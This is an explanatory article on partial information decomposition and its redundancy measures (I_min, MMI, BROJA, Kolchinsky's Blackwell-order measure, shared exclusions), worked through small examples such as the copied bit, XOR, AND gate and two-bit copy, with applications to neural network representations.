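# Measuring redundant information in neural network representations

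## What mutual information can and cannot say about shared information

Redundant information is information about one variable that each of several other variables carries on its own. If two newspapers print the same weather forecast, a reader can learn it from either one and learns nothing more about the weather by reading both. Similarly, many neurons in a network can carry the same information about what an image shows, and two separately trained networks can come to represent the same thing. Researchers call the variables that carry the information the "sources" and the variable that the information is about the "target".

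Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, but there is no standard measure of how much two variables reveal in common about a third. To provide one, Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed what is now called partial information decomposition (PID). PID splits what two sources reveal about a target into three kinds of information: redundant, unique and synergistic. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Researchers still disagree about how to compute these parts. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best one.

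A concept that is useful throughout a network, or to many networks trained on similar data, should appear in many places, unlike a quirk of one neuron or one training run. One way to find concepts is therefore to look for information that many parts of a network, or many networks, share. The theory of natural latents formalizes this idea mathematically by defining an abstraction partly by its redundancy.

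### The standard quantities

The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has an entropy of 0.811 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. The suit of a card drawn from a full pack has an entropy of 2 bits, because the four suits are equally likely. Learning the card's colour leaves 1 bit.

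Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

So the colour of the card carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about its suit. Mutual information is symmetric, so the suit also carries 1 bit about the colour. Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent.

Conditional mutual information is the amount that Y adds about X for someone who already knows a third variable Z:

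I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Bridge players call hearts and spades the major suits. For someone who knows the card's colour, learning whether its suit is major supplies the missing 1 bit. Amounts of this kind add up by the chain rule. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target T,

I(X₁,X₂;T) = I(X₁;T) + I(X₂;T|X₁)

so colour and major-or-minor together carry 1 + 1 = 2 bits about the suit.

Co-information compares what a source carries about the target by itself with what it adds for someone who knows the other source:

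I(X₁;X₂;T) = I(X₁;T) − I(X₁;T|X₂) = I(X₁;T) + I(X₂;T) − I(X₁,X₂;T)

If two onlookers both name the colour of the card, their reports have a co-information of 1 − 0 = 1 bit about its suit, because the second report adds nothing to the first. McGill introduced this quantity in 1954 as interaction information. According to *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions* (2016), researchers traditionally took a positive value as a sign of redundancy and a negative value as a sign of synergy, and so treated the two as mutually exclusive. Some works, including Williams and Beer's, subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign for three variables.

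### Activations as random variables

All of these formulas need probabilities, but an ordinary trained image classifier is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same activations. The randomness comes from the choice of input. One draws an input from a dataset, runs the network, and records the activations of interest along with the input's label. After many draws, the frequency of each combination of activations and label gives a joint distribution p(x₁, x₂, t), from which every quantity above can be calculated. Neuroscientists do much the same with living cells. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) treats a neuron's recorded activity as a series of realisations of a random variable, whose probabilities the experimenter has to estimate from repetitions.

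Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, applied this to small image classifiers. Their sources were the individual neurons of a layer, and their target was the class label, such as which of ten digits an image showed. They ran the analysis mainly on the training set, which is finite, so they could count it in full. They also built networks whose neurons could take only four or eight distinct values, which allows the mutual information between a whole layer and the label to vary. With finely graded activations, almost every input produces a different pattern, so the layer identifies the input and its mutual information with the label equals the label's entropy, whatever the network has learned.

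Researchers can otherwise choose any sources and target. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, studied pairs of attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. They let each model write 100 tokens in reply to a prompt and recorded the size of every head's output at every token. They then used a version of PID for time series to analyze how the earlier activity of two heads provides information about their later activity. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, used the written steps of a model's reasoning as sources and the final answer as the target.

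A redundancy value is meaningful only for a specified target. For example, two heads may carry the same information about a text's language but quite different information about its subject.

### A copied bit and an exclusive-or

Two very small systems show what co-information measures. In both, each source is a fair bit and so is the target.

In the first example, the target is a fair coin toss and both sources are copies of it, so X₁ = X₂ = T. Either source removes all uncertainty about the target, so I(X₁;T) = I(X₂;T) = 1 bit. The two together also carry 1 bit about the target, because the second copy adds nothing. The co-information is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1 bit.

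In the second, the sources are independent coin tosses and the target is their exclusive-or (XOR), written T = X₁ ⊕ X₂, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they agree. If X₁ = 0, T equals X₂, and if X₁ = 1, T is the opposite of X₂. In both cases T is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so H(T|X₁) = 1 bit and X₁ carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits about the target. By symmetry, X₂ also carries 0 bits. The two sources together determine T, so they jointly carry 1 bit about it, and the co-information is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 bit.

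Liardi and colleagues compare the two cases to a pair of letters. Someone can write the same plain message in both, or put an encrypted message in one and the instructions for decrypting it in the other. If one letter is lost, the recipient can still read the plain message in the remaining copy, but can no longer recover the encrypted one. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe this as a general trade-off. Redundant information is robust because several signals carry it, while the failure of a single element can destroy synergistic information.

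The XOR system also shows that conditional mutual information does not measure only what one source alone has, since I(X₁;T|X₂) = 1 bit even though X₁ by itself carries no information about the target. Halder and colleagues explain that conditional mutual information is the sum of the source's unique information and the synergy. In their toy example, the target is three independent fair bits, Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃. One source holds Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ ⊕ N, where N is another independent fair bit, and the other holds Z₂ and N. Given the second source, the first adds 2 bits: Z₁, which only the first source has, and Z₃, which can be recovered only by combining the two sources.

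### When the two effects cancel

Now put the copied bit and the XOR into one system. Let W, A and B be independent fair bits, with

X₁ = (W, A), X₂ = (W, B), T = (W, A ⊕ B)

Griffith and Koch (2012) use this as a test case in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*. Each source alone reveals W and nothing about A ⊕ B, so each carries 1 bit about the target. Together they reveal both parts of the target, which is 2 bits. The co-information is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, although the system contains one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. Griffith and Koch point out that the calculation also gives zero for each value of the target separately, so the zero does not come from averaging redundancy at some values with synergy at others.

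The reason is a matter of bookkeeping. Write R for the redundant information, U₁ and U₂ for the unique information of each source, and S for the synergy. A source alone gives access to the redundant part and its own unique part, and the pair gives access to everything:

I(X₁;T) = R + U₁
I(X₂;T) = R + U₂
I(X₁,X₂;T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves R − S, which is the co-information. Williams and Beer, who use the opposite sign, concluded that it confounds redundancy with synergy, because it gives only their difference and equal amounts of the two cancel.

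It would be natural to hope that some other combination of entropies does better. None does in general. Compare the mixed system with one in which A, B and C are independent fair bits and

X₁ = (A, C), X₂ = (B, C), T = (A, B)

Here each source holds a different half of the target, so there are two bits of unique information and nothing is redundant or synergistic. The sources share C, but C is unrelated to the target. Yet every entropy is the same as in the mixed system, with 2 bits for each variable alone and 3 bits for each pair and for all three together. Any formula built from entropies, mutual informations or conditional mutual informations therefore gives the same value for both systems. *Defining Unique, Redundant, and Synergistic Quantum Information* (2026) notes many such cases among distributions of three or more variables, and says that PID arose partly to deal with them.

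| System | I(X₁;T) | I(X₂;T) | I(X₁,X₂;T) | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Copied bit and XOR combined | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two different halves, with an irrelevant shared bit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND of independent bits | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | −0.189 |

*All values in bits.*

Mutual information still limits the values R can take. If none of the four parts can be negative, R is at least the co-information and at most the information that the less informative source carries by itself. Both limits are 1 bit for the copied bit, and the upper limit is 0 for XOR, so mutual information determines R in these two systems. In the third and fourth rows of the table, the limits are 0 and 1 bit, and the correct value is 0 in one row and 1 bit in the other.

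With three sources, even the sign of co-information no longer distinguishes redundancy from synergy. The definition extends by one more subtraction: I(X₁;X₂;X₃;T) = I(X₁;X₂;T) − I(X₁;X₂;T|X₃). Williams and Beer work out two cases. In the case of pure redundancy, all three sources are copies of a one-bit target, and the result is 1 − 0 = +1 bit. In the case of pure synergy, the target is the exclusive-or of three independent bits, so determining it requires all three, and the result is again 0 − (−1) = +1 bit.

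### Redundancy between independent sources

In the copied-bit system, the sources are redundant because they are correlated with each other. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) argued in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* that independent sources can also be redundant, although some early work on the subject argued that they cannot. Their example is the last system in the table, where the sources are again independent fair bits but the target is their logical AND, which is 1 only if both are 1.

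The target is 1 a quarter of the time, so H(T) = 0.811 bits. If X₁ = 0, the target is 0. If X₁ = 1, the target equals X₂ and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. On average that leaves H(T|X₁) = 0.5 bits, so each source carries 0.311 bits about the target. Observing a 0 in one source provides no information about the other source, but a 0 in either means that the target is 0. Harder and colleagues count this as shared information, and their measure, like the earlier one by Williams and Beer, assigns the whole 0.311 bits to redundancy. Griffith and Koch also found some redundancy here, using a different measure. The co-information does not reveal this redundancy because the synergy is larger, which makes the co-information negative (−0.189 bits).

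Harder and colleagues named the two kinds source redundancy and mechanistic redundancy. Source redundancy is already present in the sources, so it must show up as mutual information between them. Mechanistic redundancy comes from the way the target depends on the sources, and it can exist even when they are independent. Another of their examples uses two dice, numbered 0 to 5, with the target αD₁ + D₂. For α = 1, the target is the ordinary total, and a high roll on either die makes a high total more likely, so independent dice are partly redundant. For α = 6, every pair of rolls gives a different target value, so the target records both dice. Each independent die then gives information only about its own roll, and the redundancy disappears. If the dice always land on the same number, they share about 2.58 bits (the entropy of one die) for any value of α.

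Most real systems fall between these extremes, and Harder and colleagues gave no rigorous rule for separating the two kinds of redundancy in them. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) later proposed one and tested it on an AND gate whose inputs range from identical to independent. When the inputs are identical, the gate reduces to the copied bit and all 1 bit of redundancy comes from the sources, while none of the redundancy comes from the sources when the inputs are independent.

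Correlation between two neurons' activations is thus a poor guide to their redundancy about a label. The neurons may share a bit that is irrelevant to the label, as C was above, or they may be independent and still partly redundant, as the inputs of the AND gate are.

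## The redundancy lattice and the first measure of redundancy

Williams and Beer's framework has two components. The first is a structure they called the redundancy lattice, which lists and orders all the ways several sources can carry information about a target. The second is a formula for redundancy, I_min, which assigns each entry in the lattice a value in bits. According to Liardi and colleagues, researchers praised the lattice but objected to the formula almost at once.

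### Three equations for four unknowns

For two sources, the framework's three equations, given earlier, express I(X₁;T), I(X₂;T) and I(X₁,X₂;T) as sums of R, U₁, U₂ and S. The probability distribution determines the three mutual informations, but the equations have four unknowns, so the solution isn't unique. Adding an amount δ to both R and S and subtracting it from both U₁ and U₂ leaves all three sums unchanged.

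For the AND gate, each source carries 0.311 bits about the target and the two together carry 0.811 bits. If the redundancy R is 0, each source has 0.311 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.189 bits. If R is 0.311 bits, neither source has any unique information and the synergy is 0.5 bits. Both solutions satisfy the equations, as does the solution for every value of R between them. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) describes the solutions without negative parts as a line segment. The segment is a single point only when one source carries no information about the target, or none beyond what the other source already provides.

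Any one of the four unknowns determines the other three, so defining one is enough to choose a point on the segment. Williams and Beer chose to define redundancy, as most later authors have done.

### The axioms

According to Harder and colleagues, Williams stated in separate work three axioms that a definition of redundancy should satisfy. The axioms apply to groups of sources, where a group is either one source or several sources read together. The redundancy R(A₁; …; Aₖ) is the information about the target that each of the groups A₁ to Aₖ carries by itself.

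- Symmetry: the order of the groups makes no difference, so R(A₁; A₂) = R(A₂; A₁), and likewise for longer lists.
- Self-redundancy: the redundancy of a single group is its mutual information with the target, R(A) = I(A;T).
- Monotonicity: adding a group never increases redundancy, so R(A₁; …; Aₖ₋₁; Aₖ) ≤ R(A₁; …; Aₖ₋₁). The two sides are equal if the added group contains one of the groups already present.

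The last condition holds because a group of neurons carries all the information that its members carry. If neuron 1 is already on the list, adding the pair of neurons 1 and 2 cannot reduce the redundancy.

Redundancy therefore never exceeds the mutual information between any single group and the target, because removing all the other groups can only raise the redundancy and leaves exactly that mutual information. Redundancy is also never negative. To prove this, Harder and colleagues allow a group with no sources, which carries 0 bits. Adding this empty group cannot increase the redundancy, and every other group contains it, so the new redundancy is 0 and the original was at least 0.

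The axioms do not guarantee that synergy is non-negative, and more than one formula for redundancy satisfies them. Some of the axioms are also disputed. All 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compare satisfy symmetry and self-redundancy, but five violate monotonicity.

### The lattice for three sources

With three sources, information can be available in ways that "redundant", "unique" and "synergistic" do not describe on their own. Suppose the target is a one-bit message. Source 1 is the message itself, source 2 is a random key, and source 3 is the exclusive-or of the message and the key. A reader can learn the message from source 1 alone, or from sources 2 and 3 together, but neither source 2 nor source 3 alone provides any information about it. Williams and Beer write this redundancy between a single source and a synergy as {1}{23}, with one pair of brackets for each group.

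Three sources form seven groups: three single sources, three pairs and the full set. A collection of groups needs its own entry only if no group in it contains another. For example, {1}{12} has the same redundancy as {1} because of the equality condition in the monotonicity axiom. This leaves 18 collections. Each has an atom, which is the information available in exactly the way the collection specifies and in no easier way.

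| Collection | How many of this kind | The atom is information available from |
|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | 1 | any one of the three sources |
| {1}{2} | 3 | either of two particular sources |
| {1}{23} | 3 | one source alone, or the other two together |
| {1} | 3 | one particular source only |
| {12}{13}{23} | 1 | any two sources together |
| {12}{13} | 3 | one source together with either of the others |
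| {12} | 3 | one particular pair together |
| {123} | 1 | all three sources together, and nothing less |

One collection ranks below another if every group in the higher collection contains some group in the lower one. For instance, {1}{2} is below {1}{23}, because {1} contains {1} and {23} contains {2}. Any information that sources 1 and 2 each carry is also available from source 1 and from the pair of 2 and 3. Some collections, such as {1} and {2}, are not ranked relative to each other. With only two sources, the lattice has {1}{2} at the bottom, {1} and {2} above it, and {12} at the top. The atoms of these four entries are R, U₁, U₂ and S, respectively.

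### From redundancies to atoms

The redundancy of a collection is cumulative. It includes the collection's own atom and every atom lower in the lattice. Writing Π for an atom and α and β for collections,

R(α) = Σ Π(β), summed over α itself and every β below it

Rearranging gives each atom as what remains after subtracting the lower ones:

Π(α) = R(α) − Σ Π(β), summed over every β below α

Mathematicians call this step Möbius inversion. The calculation starts at the bottom of the lattice, where the atom equals the redundancy, and works upwards. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) points out that each equation then contains only one new unknown, so the redundancies determine all the atoms.

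In the message example, sources 2 and 3 each carry 0 bits about the message, so the axioms give zero redundancy to any collection that includes either one alone. This includes every collection below {1}{23} in the lattice. The two formulas defined below both give R{1}{23} = 1 bit, so its atom is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The redundancy of {1} is the 1 bit that source 1 carries, which the atom {1}{23} already accounts for, so Π{1} = 1 − 1 = 0. Source 1 has no unique information because the other two sources together can replace it.

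The lattice grows very quickly with the number of sources. For n sources, the number of atoms is the nth Dedekind number minus two, while there are only 2ⁿ − 1 mutual informations between the target and groups of sources.

| Sources | Atoms | Mutual informations with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |

A redundancy measure has to supply one missing number for two sources, 11 for three and 7,548 for five. Six sources have over 7.8 million atoms and eight have more than 5 × 10²², so a full decomposition of even a small layer of neurons is infeasible. *The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) gives a direct formula for the inversion, which avoids solving the system of equations but does not reduce the number of atoms. Williams and Beer suggested reducing the computation by working down the lattice, because once a collection has zero redundancy,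 every collection below it does too. Ehrlich and colleagues do not regard the growth in the number of atoms as a defect of PID, because many variables can encode information in that many ways.

### Redundancy measured one target value at a time

Mutual information is an average over the values of the target. Two sources can have the same average and yet be informative about different values. Williams and Beer therefore began with specific information, which measures what a group A reveals about one value t:

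I(T=t;A) = Σ p(a|t) [log₂ (1/p(t)) − log₂ (1/p(t|a))], summed over the values a of A

The quantity log₂ (1/p(t)) is the surprise of t, which is large for improbable values. Specific information is the average reduction in this surprise when t is the true value and one observes A. For each t, I_min takes the smallest specific information among the groups, and then averages over t:

I_min(A₁; …; Aₖ) = Σ p(t) minᵢ I(T=t;Aᵢ)

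Williams and Beer illustrate the formula with a target that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Source 1 reveals only whether the target is 2, and source 2 reveals only whether it is 1. When the target is 1, source 2 identifies it with certainty, which removes the full surprise of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Source 1 rules out only the value 2, which raises the probability of the true value from 1/3 to 1/2 and removes 0.585 bits.

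| Target value | Source 1 | Source 2 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 1.585 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Average | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.585 |

*Specific information in bits.*

The redundancy is 0.585 bits, which leaves each source with 0.333 bits of unique information, and the synergy is also 0.333 bits. Williams and Beer connect the unique information to the one value that each source can identify by itself, and the synergy to the value 0, which only the two sources together can identify. The result depends on which variable is the target. If source 1 becomes the target, the old target determines it completely, so there is no synergy between the old target and source 2.

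Williams and Beer also proved that I_min never produces a negative atom, however many sources there are. For a fixed value t, adding sources to a group never lowers the group's specific information about t. Moving up the lattice replaces groups with larger ones, so the minimum specific information in a collection never falls. The contribution of t to an atom is the minimum for that atom's collection minus the largest of the minimums for the collections immediately below it. This difference cannot be negative, so the atom, which is its average over t, cannot be negative either.

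### Minimum mutual information

Reversing the order of the two operations, so that one averages first and then takes the minimum, gives a simpler formula:

MMI(A₁; …; Aₖ) = minᵢ I(Aᵢ;T)

This is minimum mutual information (MMI). In the example above, it gives 0.918 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.667 bits of synergy. I_min is never larger than MMI, because an average of minimums cannot exceed the minimum of the averages. MMI is the largest redundancy that the axioms allow.

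Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Information*, wrote this formula down mainly to criticise it. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, named it MMI and gave a reason to use it. He studied sources and targets with a joint Gaussian (normal) distribution, and proved that several of the measures then available, including I_min, reduce to MMI if the target is a single number. The proof covers every decomposition without negative parts in which redundancy depends only on how each source separately relates to the target. Intuitively, if the sources are also one-dimensional, each is a noisy reading of the target. Adding noise to the cleaner reading can imitate the noisier one, so the noisier source has no unique information about the target.

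MMI always gives the weaker source zero unique information, and the redundancy it assigns does not depend on the correlation between the sources. If two Gaussian sources each have a correlation of 0.5 with the target, each carries 0.208 bits about it. MMI counts all 0.208 bits as redundant whether the sources are uncorrelated or almost identical. Only the synergy changes, from 0.292 bits when the sources are uncorrelated to 0.013 bits when their correlation is 0.9.

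MMI remains popular because it is easy to compute. *DIPHINE* (2026), which presents a neural-network method for estimating decompositions of time series, uses MMI because it has a closed-form solution in the Gaussian case. *Partial Information Decomposition via Deficiency for Multivariate Gaussians* (2021) describes Barrett's theorem as important because it shows that the easily computed MMI agrees with a measure that has a better practical justification when the target is a one-dimensional Gaussian.

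### The two-bit copy

Harder and colleagues tested I_min on a system now called the two-bit copy. The sources X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, and the target is the pair, T = (X₁, X₂). Each source carries 1 bit about the target, and together they carry 2 bits. Since each source is a different half of the target, one would expect 1 bit of unique information from each, with no redundancy or synergy.

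Suppose the target is (0,0), one of four equally likely values. Observing X₁ = 0 raises its probability from 1/4 to 1/2, so the specific information is log₂ 4 − log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Observing X₂ = 0 does the same. The other three values give the same result by symmetry, so I_min is 1 bit. Each source also has 1 bit of mutual information with the target, so MMI is 1 bit too. The equations then give U₁ = U₂ = 0 and S = 1.

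| | Redundant | Unique to X₁ | Unique to X₂ | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I_min | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MMI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*All values in bits.*

Both measures give the same four numbers for the system that combined a copied bit with an exclusive-or, where one bit really is present in both sources. MMI cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only mutual informations, which are identical in both. I_min uses more of the distribution but still does not distinguish them.

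Harder and colleagues explain that I_min compares how much each source reveals, but not what it reveals. After observing X₁ = 0, the remaining possibilities are (0,0) and (0,1). After observing X₂ = 0, they are (0,0) and (1,0). The probability of the true value rises equally in both cases, but the observer has learned different things. Bertschinger and colleagues make the same objection to MMI, which compares the sizes of mutual informations regardless of whether the sources contain the same information. Harder and colleagues proposed a further axiom, the identity property, which requires the redundancy about a pair (X₁, X₂) to equal I(X₁;X₂). This axiom would make the redundancy zero in this example, as several later measures do.

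The same problem can distort an analysis of neurons. Wibral and colleagues describe three visual neurons and four equally likely stimuli: no bar, a short bar detected by neurons 1 and 2, a short bar detected by neuron 3, and a long bar detected by all three. Neurons 1 and 2 always respond identically, and neuron 3 responds independently of them, so one would expect 1 bit in the atom {1}{2} and 1 bit in {3}. But because each neuron carries 1 bit about every stimulus, I_min and MMI both put 1 bit in {1}{2}{3}, as if all three neurons carried the same information. They put the other bit in {13}{23}, as if it were available only by combining neuron 3 with one of the others. Someone relying on these numbers would conclude that neuron 3 alone provides nothing that the other neurons don't, although it is the only neuron that detects its part of the image.

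Bertschinger and colleagues found another fault in I_min, which can fall when the target becomes more detailed. In their example, the target is 1 a third of the time, and both sources then read 1. Otherwise the target is 0, and one source, equally likely to be either, is set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss while the other reads 0. I_min gives 0.459 bits of redundancy. Now let the target also record which source was set by the coin toss. In both of the cases with a coin toss, that source has no specific information about the target, so the minimum is zero and the redundancy falls to 0.333 bits. It falls even though the sources are unchanged and still reveal everything they revealed about the original target. MMI does not have this fault, nor does a measure later proposed in *On extractable shared information* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017).

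### Arguments in their defence

It is not obvious that the redundancy in the two-bit copy should be zero. Bertschinger and colleagues compare the sources to two agents who each see one bit. If both bits are 0, both agents know that the state is not (1,1), although neither knows what the other has seen. In game theory, a fact that both agents know is shared knowledge. It is common knowledge only if each agent also knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. On this view, independent sources can share some information, but less than a full bit. Ruling out one of four states suggests a value of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

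Another defence relies on the fact that mutual information does not depend on the names of a target's values. One can rename the four pairs A, B, C and D, which makes the target a single variable with four values rather than two separate bits. Liardi and colleagues note that it is then less clear why the sources should share nothing, and that some researchers reject the identity property for this reason. Renaming weakens the intuition that the redundancy must be zero, but it does not justify a full bit. One source separates A and B from C and D, while the other separates A and C from B and D. Whatever the names, learning the value of one source does not help predict the other.

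In Liardi and colleagues' comparison, only I_min, MMI and one later measure guarantee non-negative atoms for any number of sources. Many of the alternatives work only for two sources, and others produce negative atoms, which are harder to interpret.

MMI is also useful as a bound. Van Santen and colleagues show that, among all two-source decompositions without negative parts, it gives the most redundancy and synergy and the least unique information. It is therefore conservative for claims about unique information, but not for claims about redundancy or synergy. Suppose one neuron carries 0.8 bits about a label, another carries 0.5 bits, and together they carry 1.2 bits. MMI gives 0.5 bits of redundancy, 0.4 bits of synergy, and 0.3 bits of unique information for the first neuron. In every non-negative decomposition, the first neuron has at least 0.3 bits of unique information, but the redundancy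 could be as low as 0.1 bits and the synergy as low as zero.

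## Later definitions of redundant and unique information

Most later definitions try to distinguish sources that carry the same information from sources that only carry the same amount. They agree on simple cases such as the copied bit but disagree on others, such as the AND gate. Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against about twenty properties and found that roughly a quarter of the properties capture the main differences between the measures. In this comparison, the measures fall into groups that largely reflect the ideas behind them. Some measures start from the decisions that a source makes possible, some treat each outcome separately, and some change the dependencies between the variables. Other proposals define synergy first, or avoid deriving it from redundancy.

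### Unique information as an advantage in decisions

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not. Test 1 is wrong 10% of the time and test 2 is wrong 18% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. A doctor who has only test 1 can imitate test 2 by reversing the result at random 10% of the time. The imitation is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, just like test 2. So for any decision about the patient, a doctor with test 1 can do at least as well on average as a doctor with test 2.

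Statisticians say that test 2 is below test 1 in the Blackwell order. In general, source X₂ is below source X₁ if there are probabilities k(x₂|x₁) such that, for every target value t,

p(x₂|t) = Σ k(x₂|x₁) p(x₁|t), summed over x₁

X₂ is then a "garbling" of X₁. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that this condition holds exactly when nobody can expect to do better with X₂ than with X₁, whatever their options and payoffs. Kolchinsky (2019) points out in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy* that the condition is stricter than comparing mutual information. One source can carry at least as much information about the target as another, whatever the target's distribution, and still be worse for some decision.

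In 2014, Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay used this order to define unique information, and their measure is now known by their initials, BROJA. They argued that a source has unique information exactly when it is better than the other source for at least one decision. Whether such a decision exists depends only on how each source separately relates to the target. BROJA therefore considers every joint distribution Q that keeps both of these relationships unchanged, and takes the smallest conditional mutual information:

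U₁ = min I_Q(X₁;T|X₂), over all Q with Q(X₁,T) = P(X₁,T) and Q(X₂,T) = P(X₂,T)

Conditional mutual information is the sum of unique information and synergy. Only the synergy depends on which allowed Q is chosen, so taking the minimum over Q removes as much synergy as possible. The redundancy is the rest of the source's information, I(X₁;T) − U₁.

In the two-bit copy, the target consists of the two sources, so each target value determines both of them. The real distribution is therefore the only allowed Q, and I(X₁;T|X₂) is 1 bit. Each source has 1 bit of unique information, and there is no redundancy or synergy.

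The AND gate allows more choices of Q. When the target is 1, both inputs must be 1. The target is 0 with probability 3/4, which for each input splits into probability 1/2 that the input is 0 and 1/4 that it is 1. In the real gate, the inputs are never both 1 when the target is 0, but Q can split the 3/4 into probability 1/2 that both inputs are 0 and 1/4 that both are 1. Each input then has the same relationship to the target as before, but the two inputs are always equal. Neither adds information about the target beyond what the other provides, so the unique information is 0, the redundancy is 0.311 bits and the synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

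Critics say that BROJA overestimates redundancy by artificially increasing the correlation between the sources. For example, the inputs to an AND gate are independent, but the calculation treats them as copies of each other. Gomes and Figueiredo (2024), in *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*, make a related objection to all measures that use only each source's separate relationship with the target. In the exclusive-or, these relationships allow a target of 1 when both inputs are 0, although the target is always 0 in that case.

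A defender of BROJA can reply that someone who reads only one source cannot see how it is correlated with the other, so the correlation matters only to someone who reads both. This is a good answer if the question is how useful each source is alone, but it can lead to an odd use of the word "synergy". If the two medical tests make independent errors, test 1 alone provides 0.531 bits about the disease and both together provide 0.653 bits. BROJA assigns test 2 no unique information and counts the additional 0.122 bits as synergy, although most people would call test 2 a second opinion. Ince later disputed the premise as well. According to Liardi and colleagues, he extended the decision problem to a broader game-theoretic setting and found cases in which unique information depends on the full joint distribution.

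### Redundancy from the Blackwell order

BROJA defines redundancy only for two sources. Kolchinsky uses the Blackwell order to define it for any number, by analogy with sets. The intersection of several sets is the largest set that all of them contain. Kolchinsky replaces the sets with sources, containment with the Blackwell order, and size with mutual information:

R = max I(Q;T), over all variables Q that are below every source in the Blackwell order

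The solution identifies the content of the redundancy as well as its amount, because Q is a variable that one can examine. Kolchinsky also proves that this is the only measure that satisfies five axioms. Three are symmetry, self-redundancy and the rule that adding a source never increases redundancy. The fourth requires that redundancy stay the same when the added source is above an existing one in the Blackwell order. The fifth requires that some variable below all the sources in this order carry exactly the redundant information.

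An example with three sources shows the advantage of Kolchinsky's measure over I_min. Let A, B, C and D be independent fair bits, let the sources be (A,B), (A,C) and (A,D), and let the target be all three sources together. The sources share only A, so Kolchinsky's measure gives 1 bit. I_min gives 2 bits, because each source carries 2 bits about the target.

For the AND gate, the two inputs relate to the target in the same way, so each is a garbling of the other. Q can have this same relationship to the target, and the redundancy is again 0.311 bits. However, Kolchinsky shows that no actual variable alongside the two inputs could both have this relationship to the target and add nothing about the target for someone who knows either input. An earlier measure by Griffith and Ho requires an actual variable that meets the second condition. For the AND gate, the most informative such variable is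 the logical OR of the inputs, which is 0 only if both are 0. If the first input is 0, the target must be 0, and if the first input is 1, the OR must be 1, so the OR adds nothing about the target for someone who knows the first input. The same is true for the second input. The OR carries 0.123 bits about the target, which is the redundancy under Griffith and Ho's stricter definition.

When the target is a copy of the sources, Kolchinsky's measure equals the Gács–Körner common information, which is the entropy of the largest variable that can be computed with certainty from each source separately. For the two-bit copy this is 0, as one would want. Two fair bits that are always identical have a redundancy of 1 bit, but the redundancy falls to 0 if they differ even once in a million trials. Noise in measured activations could therefore hide almost perfect redundancy about such a target.

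Mages and colleagues use the Blackwell order differently. For each target value, they find which combinations of correct-detection and false-alarm rates each source allows when distinguishing that value from all the others. They then measure how much these sets of combinations overlap. As with I_min and MMI, the resulting atoms are never negative for any number of sources. But like them, the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy for the two-bit copy, because both bits are equally good at separating (0,0) from the other three values.

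### Redundancy calculated for each outcome

For a single outcome, a source reading x provides

i(x;t) = log₂ (p(t|x)/p(t))

bits about the target value t. This number is negative if x makes the true value less probable. For example, if the inputs of an AND gate are 0 and 1, the target is 0. Seeing only the 1 lowers the probability of a 0 from 3/4 to 1/2, which gives −0.585 bits. The reading is correct, but it points towards the wrong answer. Researchers call this misinformation. Averaged over all outcomes, a source's mutual information with the target is never negative, but the atoms of a decomposition can be.

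Makkeh and colleagues base their measure, shared exclusions, on a statement that follows from either source. Someone who sees that X₁ = x₁ knows that "X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂" is true, and so does someone who sees that X₂ = x₂. The statement rules out exactly the outcomes that both readings rule out. The redundancy for one outcome is the information that the statement provides about the target:

r = log₂ (p(t | X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂)/p(t))

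The total redundancy is the average over all outcomes. In the two-bit copy, if both bits are 0, the statement rules out only (1,1). This raises the probability of (0,0) from 1/4 to 1/3 and gives log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The other outcomes give the same value. The comparison of the sources to two agents also suggested this value.
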